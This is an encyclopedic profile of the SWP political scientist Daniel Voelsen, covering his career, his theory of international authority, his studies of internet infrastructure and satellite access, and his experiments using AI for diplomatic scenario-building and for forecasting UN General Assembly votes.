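# Daniel Voelsen: career, research and views on digital technology in world politics

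## Academic training, career and role at SWP

Daniel Voelsen is a political scientist who studies how states, companies and international organisations compete for control over digital technology. He heads the Global Issues research division at Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik (SWP), the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, a foreign-policy research institute in Berlin. SWP's profile page, *Dr. Daniel Voelsen*, lists his fields as cyber-security, digital policy, internet governance and technology policy. Internet governance means making the technical and political rules that keep the internet working as one network. Voelsen came to these subjects from political theory, after a doctorate on foreign rule and several years of research on how government works where the state is weak.

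### The institute and its publications

SWP advises the German government and the Bundestag, the German parliament, on foreign and security policy, and briefs the European Union, NATO and the United Nations. Private founders set it up in 1962 in Ebenhausen, near Munich. The federal government has funded it since January 1965, after a unanimous vote in the Bundestag, and it has been based in Berlin since January 2001. It has about two hundred permanent staff, roughly seventy of them researchers, according to a brochure by SWP (2021). SWP is legally a private foundation but is mostly publicly funded. In 2024 it received €18.6 million through the budget of the Federal Chancellery, up from €12.5 million in 2015, and this grant covers all of its core activities. SWP raised another €5.4 million that year from outside funders for specific projects, more than twice the 2015 figure.

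The government therefore finances the institute that advises it, and SWP's independence depends on rules about who may steer the research. SWP takes no commissions and sets its own agenda. Its supervising Council consists of one representative of each parliamentary group, senior officials from the ministries, and members from academia and public life. None of these three contingents has a majority, and elections need two thirds of the votes. SWP's *Legal Status* makes publishing its findings part of the foundation's purpose only "where appropriate". Published papers are only part of an SWP researcher's work, because much of the advice happens in closed meetings under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

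Those papers come in two main formats, and Voelsen has published in both. The shorter is the *SWP-Aktuell*, or *SWP Comment* in English, usually four to eight pages on a current question. The Director of Research reviews it and decides on publication. It has no footnotes, so readers cannot trace a claim to its source from the text alone. Authors must instead show their sources to an in-house fact-checker, who verifies quotations, dates, figures and other factual statements. The longer format is the *SWP-Studie*, or *Research Paper*. A colleague, normally from a different research division, writes a full assessment of it, and then the institute's director or another member of the executive board reviews its method, argument and political relevance. SWP calls the first stage peer review, but both reviewers belong to the institute, whereas academic journals use outside referees.

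### From political theory to technology policy

Voelsen belonged to the 2008 cohort of the Berlin Graduate School for Transnational Studies, a doctoral programme. His supervisors were the political theorist Bernd Ladwig and the public administration scholar Wolfgang Seibel, according to *Dr. Daniel Voelsen*, an alumni page of the Berlin research cluster SCRIPTS. Neither that page nor his SWP profile lists his first degrees or where he took them. He published some early work, including *The Global Debate on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), under his former name, Daniel Jacob.

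From 2010 to 2017 Voelsen was a research associate at Freie Universität Berlin, in the large research centre "Governance in Areas of Limited Statehood", which the German Research Foundation (DFG) funded from 2006 to 2017. The centre's premise was that the modern Western state, with full sovereignty and a monopoly on legitimate force, is an exception both in history and in the world today. Elsewhere, governments often cannot enforce their decisions, and international organisations, firms and civil society groups provide part of the order that a state otherwise would. According to the DFG's project record, *SFB 700*, the central question was how governance under such conditions can be both effective and legitimate.

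Ladwig led one of the centre's projects, on human rights and collective self-determination under limited statehood. Voelsen's publications from these years cover related themes. *Human Rights Obligations of Non-State Actors in Areas of Limited Statehood* (Jacob, Ladwig and Oldenbourg 2012) deals with the duties of actors other than states. The author note to *Justice and Foreign Rule*, the book based on Jacob's doctorate, describes a postdoctoral researcher working on normative theories of international relations and the future of democracy, and does not mention digital technology. Voelsen turned to that subject later, but the earlier interest in power outside the state is clearly useful in a field where companies run much of the infrastructure.

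Voelsen spent time abroad at Columbia University, New York University and the University of Cambridge. SWP lists all three stays under 2010–2017, but SIWPS's *Daniel Voelsen*, a page of Columbia's Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies, dates the Columbia visit to 2009–2010 and describes Voelsen as a doctoral candidate at the time. The most likely explanation is that SWP's short CV groups the stays loosely.

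In 2017 Voelsen moved from academic research to policy advice at SWP. The institute was already familiar to him, since it had participated in the research centre, as had the German Foreign Office. He joined as a research associate and became one of the coordinators of SWP's Cyber Cluster. In 2021 he took over the Global Issues division.

### The Global Issues division

The division studies global governance, meaning the rules, organisations and practices by which states and others handle shared problems without a world government. According to SWP's *Global Issues*, the division's researchers share an interest in the preconditions, potential and limits of global cooperation that is both rule-based and efficient. Their subjects are much broader than Voelsen's own and include climate and energy policy, migration, development cooperation, the international financial system and the United Nations.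 Publications from October and November 2026 dealt with the crisis of the chemical industry, American pressure on German drug prices, the COP31 climate conference and cuts to the funding of refugee statistics. One chapter, on trade in digital technologies and the erosion of democracy, came closer to Voelsen's field.

According to SWP, Voelsen takes part in conceptual debates about conflict and cooperation in the global order as head of the division, in addition to his research on technology. He has also published a dataset on voting in the UN General Assembly, a subject that spans the division's work, with resolutions sorted by issue.

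Voelsen very probably still held the post in December 2026. His SWP profile named him as head at the end of May. In November, the division's English page and its German counterpart, *Globale Fragen*, both listed the same four specialisms for the first of the division's heads as Voelsen's profile did for him.

### Collaborators

Voelsen writes with different co-authors on different subjects. He wrote a 2018 paper on the regulation of artificial intelligence with Marcel Dickow, and a 2019 Comment on 5G mobile networks and the technological rivalry between the United States and China with Tim Rühlig and John Seaman. In 2022 he published an SWP-Aktuell on content moderation in authoritarian states with Paula Köhler, a Comment on India's digital policy with Christian Wagner, and a journal article on the changing internet and the global digital order with Julia Pohle of the WZB Berlin Social Science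 Center. *Der Global Digital Compact der Vereinten Nationen* (2024), written with Voigt, covers the role of the United Nations. Voelsen has also worked with Alexandra Paulus on technology policy. Lars Brozus, deputy head of the division since 2021, specialises in strategic foresight, the structured study of possible futures. Before joining SWP in 2010, Brozus was managing director of the same Berlin research centre where Voelsen worked.

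### Public role

Little of Voelsen's documented work involves the press. He spoke to the American broadcaster NPR in 2019 about Huawei and German 5G networks, and he wrote about the geopolitics of digital technology for the magazine *Internationale Politik* in 2020. His SWP profile lists no panel appearances or seats on outside advisory bodies.

The fullest account of Voelsen in an advisory role comes from the Bundestag. On 18 October 2023, its Committee on Digital Affairs held a public hearing on international digital policy while the government was drafting its first strategy on the subject. Eight experts each gave a five-minute statement. Party groups had proposed seven of them, and the committee's chair, Tabea Rößner, had proposed Voelsen, according to the Bundestag's *Liste der Sachverständigen* (2023).

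Voelsen began with a definition, since no German government had written such a strategy before. Following the sociologist Max Weber, he treated politics as the attempt to gain power to advance one's own interests. He defined digital policy as politics concerning digital technologies, and considered it international when it reaches beyond a single state. The Bundestag's verbatim record, *Wortprotokoll der 46. Sitzung* (2023), shows that he also included the power of non-state actors. His longer written submission, *Schriftliche Einreichung im Vorfeld der Anhörung des Ausschusses für Digitales* (2023), applied the definition to ministries' activities abroad. An activity counts as international digital policy if it bears directly on who holds power over digital technologies internationally; having a digital component is not enough.

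His assessment was bleak. The confrontation between the United States and China was forcing Germany to reweigh its political and economic aims, authoritarian states were using digital technology to secure their rule, and the United Nations was increasingly blocked. He concluded that Germany's priority should be to defend the spaces of freedom that still exist in the global digital order. He granted that this sounds defensive, but argued that German aims met strong resistance beyond close allies, so Germany first had to stop authoritarian models from spreading further and preserve the institutions that more ambitious cooperation would later need.

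Voelsen named three places for Germany to start. At the United Nations, it should resist any weakening of human rights protection in the negotiations on a cybercrime convention and contribute its own ideas to the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation then under discussion. It should help companies, researchers and civil society groups take part in technical standard-setting, because open standards allow competition and innovation. It should also fund the development and international spread of encryption technology, on the model of the Open Technology Fund in the United States.

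Choosing partners was harder. Germany has little influence alone, Voelsen wrote, and its obvious partners are like-minded states such as those in the G7. But cooperation only among liberal allies could harden existing divisions, so he wanted Germany to remain committed to the United Nations and the G20, and to strengthen private actors who do not follow the logic of national geopolitics. This last proposal needs qualifying, because in the same text he counted large corporations among the threats to open standards and denied that non-state actors have the legitimacy to take binding political decisions. He limited their role to certain matters and suitable forums, and largely left politicians to decide where those limits lie in a given dispute.

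A related tension concerned digital sovereignty, the ability of a state or the EU to decide for itself about the digital technology it relies on. Rößner called it decisive for Germany's capacity to act. Pohle, also one of the experts, pointed out that Germany had long supported the multistakeholder model, in which companies, technical experts, civil society and governments share decisions about the internet. Sovereignty gives state regulation more weight, and she thought the government had not settled how to combine the two. She suggested treating the layers of the internet differently, with one approach for protocols and infrastructure and another for matters such as cyber-security that clearly belong to states. Voelsen did not use the word sovereignty in his opening statement. He treated the future mandate of the Internet Governance Forum, a UN-convened meeting open to all these groups,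 as the test of how multistakeholder formats should relate to negotiations between governments.

In the written text, Voelsen also argued that relations with the United States, Germany's closest ally, were already growing more difficult in digital policy, and that the conflicts would probably sharpen if a Republican won the presidency in 2024. Much would then depend on whether Germany could put the partnership on a new basis. He asked for more staff in international forums, permanent coordination between the ministries and regular debate in parliament, and expected all of this to cost additional money. By 2024, when Voelsen and Voigt wrote about the Global Digital Compact, the government had agreed on its goals for international digital policy, though it is unknown how much the hearing contributed to them.

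## Political authority and control of the internet

Voelsen's early theory and his work on the internet both concern the right to rule. He first examined when outsiders may govern a people that did not choose them, then what authority international organisations have, and later asked a similar question about the bodies that run the internet.

### Foreign rule and international authority

An international transitional administration temporarily governs a territory whose own government has failed, aiming to create lasting peace and democracy. According to *International Governance of War-Torn Territories*, the United Nations and other multilateral organisations took responsibility for government in Bosnia, Eastern Slavonia, Kosovo and East Timor to a degree without recent precedent. This is foreign rule, so it conflicts with the idea that a people should govern itself. Voelsen, whose surname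 was then Jacob, described the problem in Abraham Lincoln's terms: such an administration might be government for the people, though it is not government of or by the people.

*Justice and Foreign Rule* argues that foreign rule can be justified. In cases of extreme state failure, Jacob argues, justice even requires it, which implies that outsiders able to help would be wrong to stay away. He starts from basic human interests and a natural duty of justice that all people have towards each other, then discusses human rights, collective self-determination and legitimacy before turning to state failure. The remaining chapters cover restoring minimally just conditions and respecting the requirements of justice.

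A critic could agree that outsiders have duties towards people in a collapsed state but deny that they must take over the government, since money, troops or mediation might be enough. The argument also cannot settle any particular case, because whether a state has failed badly enough and whether foreign administrators can repair the damage are empirical questions. Jacob lists Iraq with Bosnia, Kosovo and East Timor, although in Iraq foreign states had overthrown the government themselves.

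In 2019 Voelsen turned from territories to organisations in *International political authority*, an article written with Leon Valentin Schettler. Scholars used to see states as the only institutions that claim political authority, but many now find it at the international level too. Voelsen and Schettler examine three versions of this view: Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore's account of international bureaucracies, David Lake's "relational" authority and Michael Zürn's "reflexive" authority. They credit these accounts with revealing forms of power that researchers had mostly overlooked, but object that the accounts obscure what distinguishes authority from other forms of power.

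For Voelsen and Schettler, a political authority explicitly claims the right to rule. People who consider the claim justified have a content-independent reason to comply, meaning that they follow a rule because of who made it, whatever it says. A driver who waits at a red light on an empty road has this kind of reason, while a government that changes its budget to get a loan is acting for the money. The World Bank, the article's main example, exercises considerable power but has no political authority under this definition, because it explicitly avoids claiming any.

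Voelsen and Schettler argue that scholars who count every form of influence as authority lose the standard by which to criticise international organisations and overestimate how much international authority exists. They see hierarchy as useful where it allows states to coordinate and where states broadly accept the claim to rule, and conclude that the world needs more authority of this kind.

How much authority a given organisation has depends on what its officials claim and what governments believe. An argument about concepts cannot establish this, although it can show that scholars have confused two things. People may also consider a claim justified when it is not, and only a claim that is justified would serve as a standard for criticism. Any international authority is likely to be narrow because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Authority* points out, international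 bodies are created by treaties whose purposes and terms limit what they may decide.

### Centrality as a source of power

Much of the power over the internet involves no claim to rule. Google, for example, can choose which service its browser uses to look up web addresses without claiming any right to rule. Pohle and Voelsen (2022) study this kind of power in *Centrality and power* using network theory, which looks at the connections between actors.

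In network analysis, centrality describes how well placed an actor is. GESIS, a German social science institute, distinguishes between an actor's number of direct connections (degree centrality) and its position as a bridge between others (betweenness centrality). A company with millions of users has many connections, while a company that owns the only cable to an island is a bridge and can slow, filter or cut traffic between the island and the rest of the world. Most of the dangers in Voelsen's infrastructure studies come from bridges, and he calls the actors who control them gatekeepers.

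Debates about the future of the internet usually set a liberal vision against an authoritarian one. Pohle and Voelsen add another conflict, between centralising and decentralising the internet's technical foundations and its governance. They trace it from the "exceptionalists" of the 1990s, who thought the internet would escape ordinary state rule, to governments' recent pursuit of digital sovereignty. They find that power over the internet is spreading to more actors while new points of central control emerge. *Das Netz und die Netze*, their German article of the same year, makes clear that democratic states, as well as authoritarian ones, want sovereign power over applications and infrastructure, while large technology companies want exclusive control over "their" digital space.

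The abstract and keywords of *Centrality and power* use the terms network, power, sovereignty and fragmentation, but not the earlier theory of authority. Network analysis can show that a company holds a key position. The 2019 theory would be useful for the separate question of whether the company should hold it.

### ICANN and the limits of voluntary cooperation

Voelsen applied the theory of authority to the internet's infrastructure in *Cracks in the Internet's Foundation* (2019). He wanted to explain why known weaknesses go unrepaired although engineers have solutions. He drew on technical standards, documents from international organisations, press reports of incidents and earlier research. Following Thomas Risse and Tanja Börzel, he defined governance as institutionalised coordination that produces binding rules or provides collective goods, regardless of who does it.

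Private bodies provide most of the internet's common standards. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), for example, develops protocols that anyone may use free of charge, but it cannot force anyone to adopt them. Under the multistakeholder model, all interested parties may participate, but in practice participation requires so much technical knowledge that companies dominate. When Voelsen wrote, ten of the twelve members of the board that supervises IETF standard-setting worked for internet companies, and the other two were university scientists.

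ICANN, the California-based organisation that manages the internet's names and addresses, is an exception because it makes binding rules. Every device online has a numerical address, and the Domain Name System (DNS) is the directory that matches names such as example.com to these addresses. The directory is strictly hierarchical. ICANN manages the root zone, the central database at the top, and assigns each ending to a registry, such as DENIC for .de. Registries leave the allocation of individual names to registrars. Almost everyone accepts ICANN's authority over this task because a single directory needs someone to manage it.

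ICANN's relationship with the United States is controversial. The US Department of Commerce oversaw the root zone until 2016, when ICANN took over on the condition that no state or international organisation would control it. ICANN remains subject to American jurisdiction, and in 2018 a US agency publicly raised the possibility of reversing the handover. Voelsen noted that Washington had not openly used this influence, but this dependence matters again in his 2026 scenario of a conflict with the United States.

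The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) cannot make binding decisions. It grew out of a UN summit in 2005 and consists mainly of an annual conference, whose discussions are meant to lay the groundwork for voluntary cooperation and for decisions made elsewhere. By 2018 it was in difficulty. France agreed to host that year's meeting only a few months beforehand, and critics complained about the influence of states and the UN's demands on host countries.

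Voelsen gives three reasons why voluntary cooperation breaks down. It relies on trust, which was easier when the people building the network knew each other. It also needs agreement on the goal, and private bodies usually lack the legitimacy to decide when people disagree. For this point he cites an earlier chapter he wrote with Ladwig and Cord Schmelzle. Finally, companies have little reason to pay for improvements that earn them nothing.

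All three problems affect routing, the process that directs data across the internet. Network operators use the Border Gateway Protocol to tell each other which destinations they can reach and how quickly. Nobody systematically checks these announcements, so an operator can announce a false route, draw other people's traffic onto its own network and then analyse or block it. In July 2018 Iran's telecommunications company diverted traffic for the messaging service Telegram for about an hour, which made the service unusable. The US National Security Agency has used the same technique. Engineers have proposed certificates that would identify the source of each announcement, but some intelligence services benefit from the lack of checks, and operators would have to pay for the upgrade and reveal more about their capacity.

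With undersea cables, the conflict is mainly about cost. Private companies own about 95 percent of them and save money by reusing routes and landing points, so almost all data connections between Europe and Asia pass through the Suez Canal. When Tonga's only cable failed in January 2019, the country depended on a limited satellite link for about two weeks. No case of a state deliberately cutting a cable had yet become public.

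These incidents show that the weaknesses are real and that states exploit some of them. They are weaker evidence that the multistakeholder model is to blame. Voelsen reports that 70 to 80 percent of websites already used encryption certificates, which spread without a global authority requiring them. He presents the figure as a shortcoming, but it suggests that some security measures can become widespread through voluntary adoption.

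Voelsen found no suitable candidate for a stronger global authority over the internet. ICANN could in principle make security measures a condition for assigning domains, but it lacks the legitimacy to decide political disputes. It had already failed to settle one between the company Amazon and the countries of the Amazon region over the domain ending .amazon. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, has a better claim to legitimacy because all states negotiate there. But it decides by consensus, and its members disagree about whether it should deal with the internet at all. At its 2018 conference in Dubai, Arab states failed to win more government rights over domains, and European states failed to open an ITU working group to non-governmental participants.

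Voelsen advised Germany to keep ICANN to its core technical tasks and to support private standards bodies where they work well. He wanted the EU to pursue improvements that had no chance of being adopted globally. It could require internet providers to encrypt DNS queries and network operators to give priority to secure routes. He acknowledged that European rules could help to split the internet, and insisted that they remain compatible with the global system. That seems achievable for encrypted queries, but harder wherever European governments disagree about surveillance.

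Voelsen used "split" to mean separate address systems or basic protocols, which went beyond the existing differences in national laws on websites and platforms. In April 2019 the Russian parliament passed a law that prepared the way for a national DNS, and Google and Mozilla were offering their own DNS services. Voelsen expected a split to concentrate power, because whoever controlled the links between networks could decide what crossed them. In the study he called the most far-reaching possibilities speculative. He was much blunter the same month in *One World, Two Visions, Multiple Nets?* (Voelsen, 2019), a working paper for the IGF meeting in Berlin. In that paper, which SWP did not review, he wrote that powerful actors were deliberately provoking fragmentation down to the internet's technical core.

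Other researchers are more sympathetic to national control. *Infrastructural power*, an article that classifies state strategies for controlling the internet, also links the shift towards local control to the shortcomings of the multistakeholder model. But it argues that some of these strategies could protect weaker states from powerful governments and companies that exploit their dependence. This is a serious objection to treating fragmentation mainly as a danger, since a country without its own controls may already be subject to control by foreign governments or companies.

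### Huawei and the rivalry between the United States and China

The dispute over 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, brought these questions to a wider public. Germany had to decide whether the Chinese company Huawei could help build its network, which the Trump administration strongly opposed. In March 2019, NPR interviewed Voelsen for an item on the backlash Germany risked from Washington if it hired Huawei. His Comment with Rühlig and Seaman, published that June, treated 5G as a test of Europe's digital future and discussed how Europe could take the initiative. In *Cracks in the Internet's Foundation*, Voelsen used Huawei's strong involvement in shaping the 5G standard to show that companies also compete for power in formally voluntary bodies.

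Voelsen and Matthias Schulze wrote *Digital Spheres of Influence* (2020), a chapter in an SWP study of the strategic rivalry between the United States and China. Voelsen cited the chapter in *Internet from Space* (2021) when arguing that reliance on a single technology usually brings economic dependence, which governments can use as political leverage. He recommended a mix of technologies so that Europe would not depend too heavily on any one company or country.

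In 2019, Voelsen advised Germany to pay particular attention to states that belonged clearly to neither of the two camps. In a 2022 Comment, he and Wagner described India as an ambivalent partner and weighed the potential and limits of cooperation on the digital economy and internet governance. His paper with Köhler that year was about services rather than infrastructure. It dealt with content moderation (platforms' decisions about which posts to remove or restrict) in authoritarian states, where an official order to delete a post can be an act of censorship.

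### Internet access by satellite

Satellites are Voelsen's most detailed example of how control over access could work. Older communications satellites orbit almost 36,000 kilometres above the equator, which causes noticeable delays in video calls. Newer ones orbit at between 160 and 2,000 kilometres and cause shorter delays, but each is in view only briefly, so an operator needs many of them. In early 2021 Starlink, a subsidiary of Elon Musk's SpaceX, had just over 1,000 in orbit and the British company OneWeb had 74. Amazon planned about 3,200, and there were reports of a Chinese network of almost 13,000. Voelsen used company plans, press reports and international rules to examine what such networks would mean for internet access, security and power.

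Residents of a remote village with no cable or mobile network can buy satellite antennas, but the operator needs radio frequencies before it can start the service. Governments register these with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) on companies' behalf, and whoever files first has priority. The country's government can still refuse a licence for its territory or attach conditions.

When a village connects to the internet by satellite, its data travels up to a satellite, perhaps across several others by laser, and down to a ground station that connects to the rest of the internet. With a cable connection, different companies would often run the local service, the exchange point and the long-distance cable, but a single satellite operator can run nearly the whole route. That operator can withdraw coverage from a region or filter data where it enters and leaves the network. Its home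 government can press it to do either, and is responsible for its activities in space under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. The village's government can ban the antennas or block the frequencies locally, but it cannot easily inspect traffic that comes down in another country.

Voelsen wrote two fictional scenarios for 2035 to explore the consequences. In "Global Oligopolies", two Western satellite constellations and one Chinese constellation sell access directly to users and carry almost 60 percent of internet traffic. The West and China use separate address systems. In 2031 a faulty software update cuts off almost all South American states, where too few cables remain to replace the satellites. In "Regulated Competition", World Trade Organisation (WTO) rules largely restrict operators to supplying local internet providers, and Europe has its own constellation. American and Chinese pressure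 still leaves large parts of the world with access to only one system.

Both scenarios end with three constellations, so the number of operators cannot explain why one turns out worse. The scenarios differ in who owns the constellations and whether the operators may also sell to end users. Governments can influence both of these factors, which makes the comparison useful for planning. But it does not test whether the policies would work, because Voelsen wrote the outcomes himself, and he says they are not forecasts.

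Some of the technical assumptions are also doubtful. At the capacity Starlink then claimed, 10,000 satellites could exchange about 170 terabits per second with users on the ground, slightly less than the 180 planned for a single undersea cable, 2Africa. Satellites would have to become far more capable for cables' share of intercontinental traffic to fall from 90 percent in 2025 to 20 percent in 2035, as it does in the first scenario.

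Voelsen's advice was more cautious than the scenarios. He wanted satellites to supplement fibre and undersea cables. He also wanted Europe to agree common licence conditions, defend open standards and build its own constellation. He put the public cost at several billion euros and thought it justified even if the largest projects failed, because the technology would advance anyway. He wanted WTO rules to separate running satellites from selling access, although he acknowledged the WTO was under growing pressure. In September 2021 an SWP-Aktuell (SWP 2021) repeated the warning about concentrated power and added that satellite networks could become part of the rivalry between the United States and China.

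Starlink was regarded as an experimental alternative to cables and ground networks until the war in Ukraine, when it suddenly became the country's communication lifeline, according to EU Cyber Direct's *Satellite internet access in times of cyber conflict*. This supports both Voelsen's view that satellites can make communications more resilient and his concern about dependence, since a country at war was relying on a foreign company.

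Adding a second system is not always realistic. *Holding Space for Human Rights* (2025), a report on governing satellite internet by the digital rights group Access Now, considers alternatives such as mesh networks, in which devices pass data to one another. These networks are resilient and easy to expand, but they need technical skills and a stable power supply. Voelsen's preferred mix of technologies is therefore hardest to achieve in poor and remote areas, where people are most likely to depend on satellites.

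## Artificial intelligence in diplomacy and international regulation

Voelsen has written about artificial intelligence (AI) both as a technology that governments should regulate and as a tool for diplomats. A short 2018 paper covers both. He later tested diplomatic uses of AI in a pilot project with the German Foreign Office. In 2025, he advised Europe to plan without global rules for AI.

### The 2018 case for regulation

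Voelsen wrote the 2018 paper with Marcel Dickow, then head of SWP's International Security division. It deals mainly with machine learning, in which software learns from many examples how to classify new cases. They called the systems of the time "weak" AI because each could solve only one kind of problem. A program trained on photos of dogs and cats, for instance, could not recognize a wolf. Nobody yet had a plan for building "strong" AI that could think in concepts. By December 2026, AI agents could often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, and AI had helped solve long-open problems in mathematics.

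The argument for regulation started from two weaknesses of AI systems. Their results are only as good as their data, and people struggle to understand how they reach those results. If past records show mostly men in senior posts, a system may rate men as better managers. Hiding applicants' gender does not fully solve this, because other details in an application can correlate with gender. The system will also produce an answer when its data are inadequate, with no warning that the answer is unreliable.

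Voelsen and Dickow wanted to regulate AI in politically sensitive areas, such as crime forecasts by the police, court sentencing, autonomous weapons, and companies' decisions about credit and job applicants. They built on existing law, using human rights treaties for police and companies and international humanitarian law for armed forces. Governments and companies would have to disclose where they use AI, keep people in control of it and make clear who is responsible for the results.

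They illustrated human control with a fictional company whose software analyses satellite images and suggests how to deploy German troops abroad. An independent body first checks whether the training data suit the task. The local commander then examines each suggestion in a documented procedure and confirms or corrects it; clicking "yes" on a screen is not enough. This procedure would be hard to maintain in combat, because checking every suggestion properly would sacrifice much of AI's speed, which is one of its main attractions.

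In foreign policy, they expected AI to help governments detect crises early, analyse migration and forecast the effects of their decisions. The Foreign Office was already setting up a data system for crisis prevention. They advised the government to check whether the data and the method suited each question, and thought even the best AI could not replace political judgement. They also wanted parliament and government to understand how such systems were used, though they admitted secrecy in foreign policy makes this difficult.

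### An experiment with a failed customs union

In *Diplomacy and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the former German ambassador Volker Stanzel and Voelsen asked whether AI could help diplomats prepare and conduct negotiations. They proposed judging AI by whether it saves time and resources and whether it gives negotiators insights that improve their chances. They found no reliable sign that any government was using AI systematically for this purpose, so they explored two past negotiations.

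The first was the plan for a customs union between Germany and Austria in 1930 and 1931. The settlement after the First World War prohibited the two countries from merging, and France and Czechoslovakia opposed anything that looked like a step towards it. German diplomats therefore kept the plan secret and intended to present it as purely economic. A Vienna newspaper revealed it on 17 March 1931. Austria's banks then fell into crisis, and France offered help only if Austria renounced any change to its international status. Both governments gave up the plan that September.

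Stanzel and Voelsen reconstructed these events from German diplomatic files. They then asked Aleph Alpha, a German company developing a large language model, to generate scenarios. The only input was a short summary of an instruction telling the German ambassador in Paris to defend the project without embarrassment. The model produced five possible continuations. In one, Germany wanted to exclude Austria from the customs union, which made no sense. Another included the idea of bringing in Czechoslovakia, which Stanzel and Voelsen considered useful because it had not played a major role in German strategy.

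But the German foreign minister had already received similar advice in February 1931, when Gerhard Köpke, head of the Foreign Office's political department, proposed admitting both France and Czechoslovakia as equal partners. Stanzel and Voelsen quote the proposal but could not find out why nobody took it up. The model's best suggestion would therefore have added little. The model had probably also learned from texts written after 1931, some of which may have explained why the project failed.

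The experiment shows that a model can produce scenarios faster and more cheaply than a group of experts. But Stanzel and Voelsen did not compare the model's ideas with those of experts, and they left open whether the ideas were good enough to give negotiators an advantage. They thought the model would be most useful for challenging habits of thought, with diplomats sorting the useful suggestions from the absurd ones.

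### Forecasting a vote at the United Nations

The second case was a dispute in the UN General Assembly over a resolution Russia introduced in November 2019 to begin work on a new cybercrime convention. The United States and the EU states opposed it because they feared it would undermine the human rights protections in the Council of Europe's existing Budapest Convention. A milder Russian resolution had passed the year before by 94 votes to 59, with 33 abstentions and seven states not taking part. Opponents needed to know which governments might change their position.

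Twenty-nine governments had already committed themselves by writing or sponsoring the 2018 draft, and 31 by declaring their opposition in committee. That left 133, too many to consult individually without a large staff in the weeks before a vote.

To build a forecast, Stanzel and Voelsen worked with two SWP data analysts, Paul Bochtler and Rebecca Majewski, and regularly exchanged ideas with the Foreign Office's crisis early-warning unit. They used the first version of SWP's voting dataset, *United Nations General Assembly Resolutions* (Voelsen, Bochtler and Majewski 2021). They selected disputed human rights resolutions from the dataset that return every year or two in slightly different form, because these show when a state changes its vote. They added information on each state's political system, economy, diplomatic capacity and membership of international organisations.

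The model learned from sessions 49 to 72 of the General Assembly and then forecast changes in sessions 73 and 74. For the cybercrime resolution, it listed 37 states as likely to change their position. Stanzel and Voelsen removed the United States, Canada and South Korea, which were obviously not going to reconsider their opposition, and compared the remaining 34 with the vote on 27 December 2019. The resolution passed by 79 votes to 60, with 33 abstentions and 21 states not taking part.

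| | State changed position | State did not change |
|---|---|---|
| On the corrected list | 21 | 13 |
| Not on the list | 19 | 140 |

Of the 34 states on the list, 21 (about 62 percent) did change position. That is much better than chance, since 34 states picked at random would have included about seven of the 40 that changed. But the model missed almost half of the changes, and its overall accuracy of 83 percent was only slightly better than the 79 percent that a forecast of no changes would have achieved.

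The list would also have been less useful to Germany than Stanzel and Voelsen suggest. They argue that a rejection would have been within reach if the ten listed states that voted for the 2018 resolution had been persuaded to drop their support. On the 2018 figures, the resolution would still have passed by 84 votes to 59 if all ten had abstained, and by 84 to 69 if all ten had voted against it. The 2019 vote was closer, but the opponents would still have needed ten supporters to switch to voting no, which is harder to obtain than an abstention.

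The wider pilot on human rights resolutions had similar results. The model could predict most changes only if it also produced many false alarms, and it worked better for some countries than for others, which the team could not explain. Stanzel and Voelsen suggested adding diplomats' knowledge, such as the fact that states tend to vote with their regional group, and new information like the result of the committee vote. They did not compare the model's forecasts with those of diplomats, although they considered this comparison essential for deciding whether AI adds anything.

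More capable AI would probably improve some of these results, but some obstacles would remain. Machine learning detects patterns but cannot by itself establish causes, so it might identify wavering governments without showing what would persuade them. A model trained on past votes is also poorly suited to predicting surprises. Stanzel and Voelsen contrasted diplomacy with chess, where the rules are fixed and a computer can work through the possible moves. In diplomacy, governments can change the rules, link one negotiation to another or leave the talks.

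### Advice to the Foreign Office

Stanzel and Voelsen concluded that AI could become an important, possibly indispensable, tool for negotiators. They recommended that Germany experiment widely and evaluate each use separately. Text analysis, for example, could compare successive drafts of an agreement or show which delegations were proposing similar changes. Automated news monitoring could detect signs of disagreement within another government. They were more doubtful about building personality profiles of foreign diplomats from public material, which raises legal and moral questions and can easily produce false generalisations.

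Stanzel and Voelsen also proposed a data strategy for foreign policy. Ministries would systematically collect information from diplomatic practice, and they and the Bundestag administration would have enough specialists to analyse it. This is probably the most practical part of the advice, since better records would be useful even if the forecasts remained poor. The strategy would also create a security problem, because a system that combined public sources with embassy reports and intelligence would attract spies. They wanted security to be built in from the start, suppliers to be trustworthy, and problematic dependence on foreign technology to be avoided.

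Decisions about goals, acceptable concessions and risks would remain with people who have the democratic legitimacy to make them. This repeats the 2018 paper's view of political judgement, but in the later study Stanzel and Voelsen were more open to the idea that machines could eventually match such judgement. They suggested that a diplomat's "gut feeling" may rest on the brain's computing power, which a machine could in principle replace. Their objection to delegating value judgements is therefore about legitimacy, and would still apply if AI became better than diplomats at predicting the outcome of negotiations.

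### What the UN voting data can show

SWP has continued to update the voting dataset. Version 3.0, *United Nations General Assembly Resolutions* (Bochtler, Voelsen and Majewski 2024), covers all General Assembly resolutions from 10 March 1995 to 1 January 2024. SWP gives session 49 as the starting point, but the dataset covers only the later part of that session, which opened in 1994. Version 4.0 (Voelsen, Bochtler and Majewski 2025), published in February 2025, runs to January 2025.

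The UN assigns subject keywords to each resolution, and the SWP team grouped these into broader issue categories. This lets researchers study a state's votes on human rights separately from its votes on other subjects, and see whether two governments that agree on one issue also agree on another. The team also collected information on who wrote each resolution and on the corresponding drafts. Authorship can be a stronger sign of a state's position than its vote. Of the 29 states that wrote or sponsored the 2018 cybercrime draft, 26 voted for its successor and none voted against it.

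However, Stanzel and Voelsen found that over recent decades an average of only 23 percent of resolutions a year were controversial enough to require a vote. The voting record therefore overrepresents conflict and has gaps on important subjects. For example, the General Assembly adopted the UN cybercrime convention without a vote in December 2024, so there is no roll call to show which governments had reservations.

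Absences are difficult to interpret as well. A government may stay away because it wants to avoid taking sides, has too few diplomats, or does not care. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026), which uses UN votes to study the political leanings of AI models, treats absences as missing data. Stanzel and Voelsen instead listed non-participation as a separate position alongside yes, no and abstention. With their method, a small delegation's staff shortage could look like a change of policy.

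Ten states supported the 2019 cybercrime resolution in committee and then abstained or stayed away in the General Assembly less than six weeks later. Researchers can use the dataset to find such shifts across many issues and years, but they need other evidence to tell whether a government changed its mind, gave in to pressure or made a deal.

### Planning without global AI rules

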